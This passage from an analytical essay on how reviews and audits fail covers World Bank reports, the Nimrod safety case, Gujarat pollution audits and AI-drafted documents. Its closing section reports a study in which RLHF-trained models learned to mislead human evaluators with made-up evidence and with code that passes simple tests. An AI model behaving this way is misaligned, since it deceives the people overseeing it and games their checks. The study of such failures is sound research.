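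The Bank's own evaluations were more favourable. About half of the reports had the stated aim of informing public debate. When a team finished a report, its leader scored how far it had met its aims, from 0 to 1, and two managers then endorsed the score. Reports meant to inform public debate averaged 0.83, the highest average for any of the five possible aims, and team leaders gave 46% of them full marks. Yet the Bank's evaluation group had found that only 23% of the Bank's knowledge services included any indicator for tracking outcomes, so most of these scores must have rested on the team leader's opinion. If so, the two managers had little means of checking the scores they endorsed and no obvious reason to dispute them.

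Devex, a news outlet on international aid, points out in *World Bank data* that people can read a report without downloading it, and a finance ministry that commissioned one would presumably receive it directly. Many of the reports were about narrow technical questions and never needed a large audience. A World Bank blog post responding to the study said that the clients who commission reports do read them, and cited a survey in which more than three-quarters of the reports had led to changes in policies, regulations or institutions.

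That survey's results call for caution because it covered 210 projects but got answers about policy change for only 113, and team leaders could choose who responded. If none of the missing projects led to any policy change, the share drops from 77% to about 41%. Even that would be considerable influence for documents that the public mostly ignored.

Contracts for consumer products have fewer readers still. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read a small part at most. A shopper gains little by reading terms she cannot change. But a court can enforce those terms years later, so the company's lawyers have good reason to get them right even though almost no customer will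 look. Low readership is therefore poor evidence that nobody cares about the substance.

### Certificates, ethics programmes and legal structures

Unlike most reports, compliance documents need somebody's approval, and researchers can sometimes compare that approval with an independent measure of conduct. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann did this for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011). Certified facilities differed in how thoroughly they had implemented the standard, and those that had implemented it well performed better environmentally than those that had not. A customer could not distinguish the two groups by the certificate alone.

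Ethics programmes, which typically include a code of conduct and staff training, have been no better a sign of good behaviour. In 2002 Marie McKendall and colleagues compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their violations of workplace safety law, and found that companies with more developed programmes did not break the law less. The programmes may have been for show, or companies with a record of violations may be the ones that build them. It is hard to separate these explanations by comparing companies.

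Lauren Edelman and colleagues, in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Although the cases were contested, judges became more likely over time to treat an employer's formal structures, such as an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure, as evidence of compliance with the law, without asking whether the structures worked. They deferred most readily when the employees who sued had little clout.

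These rulings don't easily fit the definition of a ceremonial evaluation, because the employee who sues, unlike the warehouse workers, takes part in the review and needs the verdict to depend on substance. Yet she too lacks the power to make the evaluator examine the substance.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, while the pilots were trying to reach Kandahar, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had escaped, probably by overflowing during refuelling, and reached a duct carrying very hot air. The manufacturers had introduced the design flaws involved in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and much of his *Nimrod Review* (2009) concerns a document that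 should have revealed the danger.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Nimrod Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, which had inherited the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, the customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

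BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, which concerned the hot duct, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the task was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

Neither of the other two organisations discovered this. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then assessed the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a duct of the type in H73 had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave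 thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. To anyone who believed that, an error in the safety case would have seemed harmless. Demand for checking could therefore be low even though the reviewers' own colleagues flew in the aircraft. Unlike the county officer, who has no reason to wonder whether the warehouse plan works, the Nimrod's reviewers thought they already knew the aircraft was safe.

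The way people did the work gave them little chance to find out otherwise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the Review called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise, in which staff dug out old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. They were also working in a ministry under severe pressure. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the Review, describes repeated reorganisation and a goal of cutting the logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that ambitious people had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 needed to master their budgets.

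The Nimrod safety case was visibly incomplete. It left hazards marked "Open", and a clerk who knew nothing about aircraft could have counted them. The county officer, who checks that every heading is complete, would have sent the reports back. So the reviewers did less than a ceremonial review requires, and relied on the contractor's reputation and what its staff told them in meetings. The company's silence also involved a degree of concealment, unlike the warehouse case. BAE Systems, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), accepted full responsibility for failings in its part of the work and apologised.

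Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. If he is right, the safety case failed for some reason other than being hard to check. However, he was judging with hindsight, and his two-year inquiry took place only because an aircraft had crashed. Sloppy safety cases for aircraft that don't crash rarely get that scrutiny, so the Nimrod case cannot show how common such failures are.

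The Nimrod safety case was probably not unique. In a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave complained of "paper safety", audits that examined only process, and safety cases that ended up as "shelf-ware". In his London Review of Books essay, Hugh Pennington compared the Nimrod case to that of a butcher whose false food-safety plan had satisfied inspectors. The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009.

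### Why genre is a weak guide

Although a start-up's business plan and an aircraft's safety case are very different documents, their readers already had an answer from somewhere else. Investors got it from their contacts, and the Nimrod team from thirty years of flying. Other readers did not have to use the content. The World Bank's managers only had to endorse a score, and an official who approves an evacuation plan will probably never have to carry it out. If the document was wrong, the harm came late or fell on other people.

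These circumstances vary widely within a genre. A report commissioned by a ministry that is about to rewrite its pension law has at least one reader who must act on it, while another in the same series may have none. Suffolk County rejected the premise of an evacuation plan that officials elsewhere might have filed. A founder's business plan may mean nothing to a venture capitalist but still help the founder decide how many people to hire.

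It would therefore often be wrong to predict that business plans or safety cases escape scrutiny. It would be better to ask who has to act on the document, how soon, and what else that person has to go on. The Nimrod suggests one way to test whether the answers matter. If they do, reviewers should read the safety case for a new type of aircraft more closely than the one for an old type, even under identical rules, because the new type has no flying record to reassure them.

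### What an unread document may still do

None of these researchers measured the sensitivity of a review. Doing so requires both documents of known quality and a record of which ones passed. Kirsch and colleagues had the record but could not grade the plans. Doemeland and Trevino counted readers, who may have no role in approval. Clarke and Haddon-Cave examined documents they judged unsound, but had no matching group of sound ones.

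The studies also look mostly at what happens after somebody has written the document, although much of its value may come from writing it. A founder who has to fill in a cash-flow table may notice that the company will run out of money in March. If she changes her plans, filling in the table was useful even if every investor ignores it. The re-analysis of Honig and Karlsson's data, in which planning affected survival, is consistent with such an effect. To isolate it, a researcher would have to assign some founders at random to write plans and then make sure that no bank or investor saw them.

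The chance that someone will read a plan may also be enough to make its writer careful. A safety manager who thinks each plan has a one in fifty chance of a serious inspection may walk round the site before signing, and the 49 plans that nobody checks will then be accurate too. Field researchers who see only those 49 would wrongly conclude that the requirement achieved nothing.

Both effects depend on who does the writing. In the 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave agreed with Lord Cullen, who had led earlier disaster inquiries, that a safety case should be an aid to thinking and not an end in itself. The Ministry of Defence had paid a contractor, BAE Systems, to produce most of the Nimrod's safety case. Even if BAE Systems had done the work carefully, its engineers would have learned more from it than the officials responsible for keeping the aircraft safe.

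## What happened when inspection rules were changed

The field studies usually lacked either a record of verdicts or an independent measure of the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had both and could also change the rules for half the sites they studied. They ran a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

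### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator in a standard format. The written safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed four members with suitable degrees, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

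The plant chose the auditor and paid the bill, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. Many auditors appeared not to be taking all the samples, since a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (US$800) and plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and plant owners had gone to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits scrapped because nobody followed them up.

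The regulator wanted to know which plants were polluting. It inspected plants itself, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The problem was that the auditors were accountable to the plants, which lost nothing when a false report was accepted.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen half of them came under new rules:

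- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

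Late in the second year, the colleges also visited some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants did

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. On their return visits, the colleges found only 41% within the limit and 19% in that band. If the plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges would have found the same cluster just below the limit. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring a low one.

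The pattern held across the eight pollutants the researchers compared. In the table, an auditor "passes" a reading by reporting it as within the limit, and the readings from the return visits are treated as the true values.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the return visits | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
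| Highest sensitivity these figures allow | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The last row is calculated from the published figures, assuming that auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit. If so, they also passed 65% of the readings over the limit under the old rules and 14% under the new ones. Actual sensitivity was probably lower in both groups, partly because emissions can change between an audit and a return visit.

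False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but under the new rules auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, when only 14% belonged there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. An influx of more honest auditors to the new arrangement therefore cannot explain the result. The form of the report had not changed either. The theory of ceremonial evaluation predicts this result when reviewers gain a reason to care.

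The plants responded too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, while plants slightly over the limit could apparently ignore one. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

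The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for reporting. It depends a good deal on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate nearly in half. The researchers believe those readings are genuine because the same plants had poor records and other samples from them were also high.

### Which part of the package worked

Each treated plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment and return visits each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor whom nobody checked could have pocketed the higher fee and kept inventing figures. If plants could still choose their auditors, leniency would still have helped auditors win business, despite the return visits. And at the old fee, even a randomly assigned auditor could not have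 afforded the sampling.

The bonus started a year later than the other changes, which gives some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules declined gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Plants under the old rules showed no jump. Because this evidence comes from a comparison over time rather than from random assignment of the bonus, something else that changed at the new year could be responsible.

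Auditors reported more pollution under the new rules from the beginning, before accuracy affected their pay. They may have worried that poor results would cost them future work, or they may have stopped understating pollution because they no longer had to please the plant. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A tentative further analysis suggests that the return visits themselves improved accuracy, since auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent return visit to one of their clients.

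### Back-checks as a method

The return visits are an example of back-checking, in which an independent person repeats a random sample of an evaluator's work using the same procedure. Auditors in Gujarat knew that the chance of a repeat was one in five, but they did not know when taking their samples which readings the colleges would choose. Reported compliance fell by 15 percentage points across all the audit reports, so the new rules must have changed many readings that nobody repeated. The safety manager who walks round the site because there is a small chance of a serious inspection would be responding in the same way.

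Back-checks find the mistakes evaluators actually make, while planted errors test only for faults the experimenter thought of. But the second evaluator needs a way to find the truth that doesn't just reproduce the first one's verdict. A second county officer could walk round a fifth of the warehouses and find the misplaced assembly point, but a second accreditor who read the same college's statement about critical thinking would probably approve it again, and their agreement would be no evidence that the graduates can think critically.

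The people doing the back-checks also need to be independent. The engineering colleges never audited these plants, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Both figures rest on strong assumptions, and the cost figure includes only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

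The Gujarat auditors who invented readings knew they had not measured anything, while the county officer in the warehouse case may believe he has done his job. Better incentives can quickly change the behaviour of people who know how to find the truth and have been avoiding it, but a reviewer who has only ever checked headings might need training as well.

### Which factory inspectors find more

Some evidence on training comes from factories that supply international brands. The brands rely on social auditors, private inspectors who check working conditions against a code of conduct. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

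Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory to see whether the number of recorded violations, which averaged 6.5, depended on who inspected and who paid. The company assigned auditors mostly by language and availability, so a factory's condition should have had little influence on who inspected it, although the study was not an experiment.

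Audits recorded about 0.6 fewer violations, or 8% fewer, when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. That difference seems small compared with the Gujarat result, possibly because brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid could seldom choose a lenient inspector. If so, the power to choose the inspector may do more harm than the payment. However, the two studies measure different things, and neither tests that idea directly.

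Familiarity had a smaller effect. Teams that included someone from an earlier audit of the factory recorded about 0.3 fewer violations. Returning auditors may focus on the problems they found last time, or may have become friendly with the factory's managers. Few of the auditing managers Short and colleagues interviewed worried about this, and several pointed out that sending the same person back made the audit quicker and therefore cheaper.

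Training made a difference even though it gave auditors no new financial reason to find fault. The courses taught skills such as spotting manipulated payrolls, and taking seven more of them was associated with roughly one more violation per audit. More years in the job were also associated with more violations, though each further year added less. A postgraduate degree made no detectable difference. Some inspectors were evidently missing problems because they did not know how to find them, which is a failure of checkability.

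All-male teams recorded the fewest violations, about 0.35 fewer than all-female teams and nearly 0.5 fewer than mixed teams. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to other women. Other research suggests that women in bureaucracies tend to apply rules more strictly. The data cannot show whether teams with women learned of more violations or chose to record more of those they found.

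Nobody went back to the factories to establish the true number of violations, so for every result in the study, a longer list of violations could come from a sharper inspector or a fussier one. Earlier research on government inspectors found that beginners sometimes cite everything because they cannot yet judge which risks matter. The study is good evidence that verdicts depend on who inspects and who pays, but it does not measure what share of the real violations inspectors catch.

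The brands could have used their position to get better inspections. According to the interviews, their managers chose an auditing firm very carefully, then mostly let the firm decide which auditors to send. The managers judged the auditors much as the county officer judges the warehouse plan, by credentials they could check from the office.

### When a ceremony becomes real

In Gujarat, outsiders changed the rules. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country where the change came from within. The agency's leaders formally adopted a new budgeting system but did not follow it. To keep up appearances, they appointed staff who could run the system. The new staff believed in it, and as their influence grew, the agency began to budget by the rules it had adopted for show.

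A ceremony can thus create demand for real checking by bringing in people who take it seriously. We can't tell from one agency how often this happens, and the outcome there depended on what the newcomers believed. A firm that hires a safety officer to keep its plans in order may get someone who insists on walking round the site, or someone who just updates the signatures.

Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes a similar change at an urban elementary school, with closer attention to its costs. Accountability there had been largely symbolic until a new principal began to enforce it in classrooms where teachers were used to making their own decisions. Hallett calls this recoupling, the reverse of decoupling. The teachers called the result "turmoil". Routines they had relied on no longer counted as good work, and they became unsure what was expected of them.

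Meyer and Rowan's claim that inspection undermines legitimacy fits this school better than it fits Gujarat. An auditor in Gujarat could satisfy the new rules by taking the samples the old ones already required, but the teachers had to change how they taught to meet standards they had not chosen and did not necessarily agree with. Their distress does not show that the children learned less, and some of it might have come with any strict new manager. But it was a real harm that would not show up in a comparison of evaluation scores before and after.

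School principals sometimes bring the ceremony back to manage the stress that evaluations cause. Duncan examined how principals carry out teacher evaluations required by state law, and found that they often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show", at times helping them do it. The teacher gives a lesson that follows district policy for the formal observation, then goes back to teaching in the usual way.

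An observer could score an announced lesson with great care and still learn little about how the teacher teaches on an ordinary day. Pollution audits have the same weakness. Plants in both groups of the Gujarat experiment knew the auditor's dates in advance and could have run their filters just for the visit. Surprise visits may not help much. Among the factory audits, they found only about 0.2 more violations on average than announced ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

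Principals probably have enough information, since they work in the same building as the teachers all year. But they depend on the teachers' goodwill, much as auditors in Gujarat used to depend on the plants for business, and a harsh verdict would reduce that goodwill. An outside evaluator would remove the dependence, as random assignment did in Gujarat. It worked there because a stranger with the right equipment can measure waste water as well as anyone. A stranger who watches a few lessons may judge the teaching less well than a principal who has known the class since September, so a more independent evaluation could also be less accurate.

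## What changes when a well-formed document is cheap to produce

A review that checks only form can still weed out bad work if the form is hard to produce without doing the work. A county officer will send back a plan with half its sections blank, and the manager who left them blank probably hasn't walked round the site either. Language models make a complete plan weaker evidence that anyone has looked at the site, because they can fill in every section within minutes even if no one has.

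*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes two ways readers have been able to learn about an author from a text. One is costly signalling, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973. An action is good evidence of a hidden quality if people who lack the quality would find it not worth the effort to fake. For example, a manager who knows the hazards can write a detailed hazard list in an hour, while one who doesn't would need a tedious week. The other is proof of knowledge, since some things are nearly impossible to write without knowing the subject. AI reduces both the time and the knowledge needed to write a convincing text.

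### Form as evidence of care

Suppose half the managers who submit plans are careful. Careful managers produce a well-formed plan 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a well-formed plan came from a careful manager:

P(careful | well-formed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

The officer has raised his chance of backing a careful manager from 50% to 75% without leaving his desk. Now suppose AI lets careless managers produce a well-formed plan 90% of the time as well. The chance that a well-formed plan comes from a careful manager falls to 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%, so he can't use a plan's form to tell careful managers from careless ones. If he keeps approving every well-formed plan, he will approve 90% of all plans instead of 60%, and the county's paperwork will seem to have improved.

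His review had zero sensitivity in the sense used here, because he always passed unsound plans that were well-formed. It still worked tolerably because much of the unsound work was also untidy. Such a review can be useful for decades, then stop being useful without any change in the reviewer if unsound work becomes tidy.

A well-formed plan stops being evidence of care only if AI makes careless authors as likely as careful ones to produce it. If half the authors are careful, and AI raises the rate of well-formed plans to 90% among them but only 60% among the careless, a well-formed plan still has a 60% chance of coming from a careful author. Form can become more informative when AI helps careful authors more. For example, among managers writing in a second language, the careful half might produce a well-formed plan 45% of the time and the careless half 30%. If AI raises those rates to 90%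 and 40%, the chance that a well-formed plan came from a careful manager rises from 60% to 69%.

Both effects appeared in experiments that Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright ran in 2023 and reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026). They had 343 people write job or start-up pitches, some in their own field and some in a field they did not know, first without ChatGPT and then with it. People with hiring or investing experience judged which writers were experts. ChatGPT barely changed the plain squared error of their judgements but increased error on other measures by 4–9%. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and the judgements became more accurate. The judges could allow for ChatGPT's help because they knew which pitches it had helped with, information a county officer usually lacks.

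### Readers who adapt and readers who do not

Better evidence that a document's form was once informative comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) scored how closely coding proposals matched the job posts and used click data to estimate how long each one took. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote better-tailored ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average proposal took only about a minute and a half, so even a very small effort was enough to make the text informative.

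By 2024, a better-tailored proposal no longer predicted that the job would be finished well. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored more than twice the old average for tailoring, and among them, those that took longer to write tended to score lower. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. The value they placed on tailoring fell to about $15.

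In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the months around the tool's launch in April 2023. The link between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the worker weakened by 52%, while the link between the worker's reputation score and that decision strengthened by 22%. Tailoring also became less valuable for workers who wrote their letters without the tool.

Those employers lose money on a bad hire, and those with recent hiring experience adjusted most. Readers with less at stake may not adjust at all. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email and asked what they thought of its sender. Participants who heard nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as favourably as those who knew a person had written the message, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Suspicion may have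 grown since, and judging an acquaintance differs from approving a plan. Still, using the tools evidently did not by itself make people wary.

Polished writing can even become a sign of weaker work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication among scientific preprints without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores at a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The researchers detected AI use from abstracts alone, an imperfect method, and publication is only a rough measure of quality.

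The evidence from research funding is more mixed. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals by the same investigators at two large American universities. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), heavier AI use was associated with a funding rate about 4 percentage points higher and with proposals closer to what the agency had recently funded. There was no such funding advantage at the National Science Foundation. NIH reviewers may have been rewarding a familiar form, or AI may have helped investigators explain good projects. Across all published NIH awards, those with heavier AI use led to about 5% more papers early on. This is some evidence that reviewers were not simply fooled, though the extra papers were not among the most cited.

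### What else is lost when nobody writes

In a signalling account, the effort of writing is useful only for what it reveals. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, argue that the act of writing can matter in two other ways.

| What the writing does | Who loses if AI does it | When the loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary: it reveals something about the writer, such as effort or knowledge | Readers who have to judge the writer | Often at once |
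| Formative: it makes the writer think or learn | The writer, especially a novice, and later the people who depend on the writer's skill | Slowly, and spread over many people |
| Constitutive: it helps make the text what it is | Recipients who valued the personal act, and writers who lose a part in the practice | Often only when someone discovers how the text was made |

The constitutive function is the least obvious. In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan compared photographs and found the signatures identical, because a machine had made them. The ink looked right, but the fans wanted copies that Dylan had signed himself.

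One document can serve all these functions, and the people who rely on it need not agree on which matters. American courts, for example, require government agencies to give detailed reasons for new regulations. One view is that writing the reasons forces officials to deliberate, and another is that the effort shows how much the agency values the policy. This disagreement had little practical importance while writing the reasons took both deliberation and effort, but AI can produce them without either.

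Institutions then have to choose what to restore. An oral exam shows whether a student understands the subject, but it doesn't give the student practice in building and revising a long argument. A chatbot that questions the student may teach that skill without showing the examiner what the student can do alone. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to restore evidence first, because evaluators notice its loss immediately and usually control the redesign. They support this with argument and examples but don't test it systematically. The employers on Freelancer.com fit the pattern, since relying on reputation gives them new evidence but doesn't make anyone read the job post more carefully.

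### Two meanings of decoupling

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use "decoupling" to mean producing a document without the human work it used to require. Meyer and Rowan use it to mean a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does. Either can occur alone. A manager might have AI write the evacuation plan but drill the staff in it every month, so that staff act on it. Another might spend a week on site writing the plan and then never use it.

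When text has been separated from work and the organisation is also decoupled, the decoupling hides the damage. Staff who practise the plan will find at the first drill that the assembly point is now under an extension, but nobody finds out if the plan stays in the drawer. Nor can we expect evaluators to notice the loss of evidence here, because they weren't using it. An employer who can no longer tell good workers from bad has a problem by the end of the week, while the county officer only sees tidier plans. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) similarly predicts that compliance documents will look the same while machines take over their production.

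AI also makes a ceremonial structure easier to maintain, which could remove one way that ceremonies become real. At the government agency Tilcsik studied, staff hired to keep up appearances brought about that change, and an agency that can have AI write its budget papers may never hire them.

### A plan, a progress report and a compliance file

A plan is about what people will do later, so the most serious loss is usually what they would have learned by writing it. Suppose AI writes the warehouse fire plan from current drawings and puts the assembly point in the right place. Nobody has noticed that the side gate sticks or settled who will ring the fire brigade. In a fire people act on what they remember, so an accurate forty-page plan in a cabinet will not help them much. Less is lost when AI replaces copying from templates, because the manager who adapted a sister site's plan had already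 skipped most of this thinking.

The thinking behind a progress report often consists of finding out how the project is going. A project manager who must explain why a delivery is three weeks late has to call the supplier, and may learn that it will be six weeks late. If AI turns last month's report and a few notes into this month's, she may never make the call. If she doesn't, she loses an early warning, the funder loses evidence that somebody is watching the project, and both may discover this only when the deadline passes. An AI system connected to the delivery records might report the delay more accurately than a manager who wants to sound optimistic, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about it.

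A compliance file mostly records what people have already done, so good writing cannot make up for missing work. If the file states that a competent person inspected the warehouse racking on 3 March and nobody did, the statement is false even if the racking is safe. The constitutive function matters most here, because a signed risk assessment is supposed to be a named person's judgement. If that person signs the text without reading it, nobody has judged the risk, although the authorities can still blame the person who signed.

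AI can still do the drafting. In 2011 President Obama, who was abroad, authorised a machine to sign a bill. The White House relied on a legal opinion that a president may delegate the act of signing but not the decision. By the same reasoning, a safety officer could let AI draft the assessment and still make the judgement herself. The file would look the same if she skipped the judgement, so an inspector has to question her to find out whether she made it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that questions and answers can prove knowledge more easily than a written text, which must answer every possible question in advance.

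### When the output is all that matters

An accurate document from AI may be better than a careless one from a person, and the warehouse workers would surely prefer a correct map from AI to a wrong one from a thoughtful manager. Suppose well-formed plans are sound 80% of the time when careful managers write them and 20% of the time when careless ones do. Then 65% of the approved plans in the earlier example were sound before AI. Afterwards, half the approved plans come from careless managers who use AI, and the overall figure stays at 65% if those plans are sound half the time. If AI does better than that, the county ends up with better plans, even though a well-formed plan is no longer evidence that the manager took care.

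AI may well pass that mark on many sites, but a reviewer who checks only form cannot tell whether it has. The approved plans would look the same whether 20% or 90% of the AI-written ones were sound, and training that rewards approval could improve their appearance faster than their accuracy. The argument from accuracy is therefore most convincing where somebody can and will test the result. For example, anyone can call the numbers on an emergency contact list, and if the right people answer, it doesn't matter who typed the list.

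Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour accept that if only the output matters, nothing is lost when AI produces an equally good text. They also say that anyone who claims a loss must explain why the old activity is still essential once an alternative exists. People can reasonably disagree about whether AI drafting is more like climbing a mountain with ropes, which still counts as climbing it, or arriving by helicopter, which does not.

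They worry that institutions will adopt the output-oriented view because it is convenient. A journal that cannot tell whether authors did their own thinking may decide that it only ever cared about the finished paper. Hospitals that treat clinical notes as mere documentation will see only savings in AI scribes, although writing the notes is part of how trainee doctors learn to weigh scattered information and commit to an assessment.

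## Experiments on people checking AI-written work

Someone has to be able to tell an accurate AI draft from an inaccurate one. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving them AI output with faults the researchers already know about.

A reviewer can fail to stop an unsound document in three ways. A county officer reviewing a warehouse plan might approve it from his desk without visiting the site. He might visit and not notice that an extension has been built over the assembly point. Or he might notice and sign anyway, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with the firm. The file contains the same approval in each case, but each failure needs a different remedy.

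### What training on approval does to evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on the output of two small language models before and after the models were trained on human approval. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The other model wrote short programs. Ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

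For the questions, the researchers tried two sources of reward: a model of evaluators' verdicts on similar answers and a model of users' preferences on a public chatbot-comparison site. For the programs, they had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
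|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, public chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved more of them. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column is the second term of the sensitivity formula, measured on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

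The evaluators' effort did not drop. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They still missed errors, but three minutes is too short to read a passage of nearly 4,000 words, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find quickly. People with more time would probably have done better.

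Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58%. Yet only the earlier model's program failed any of the evaluator's own tests.

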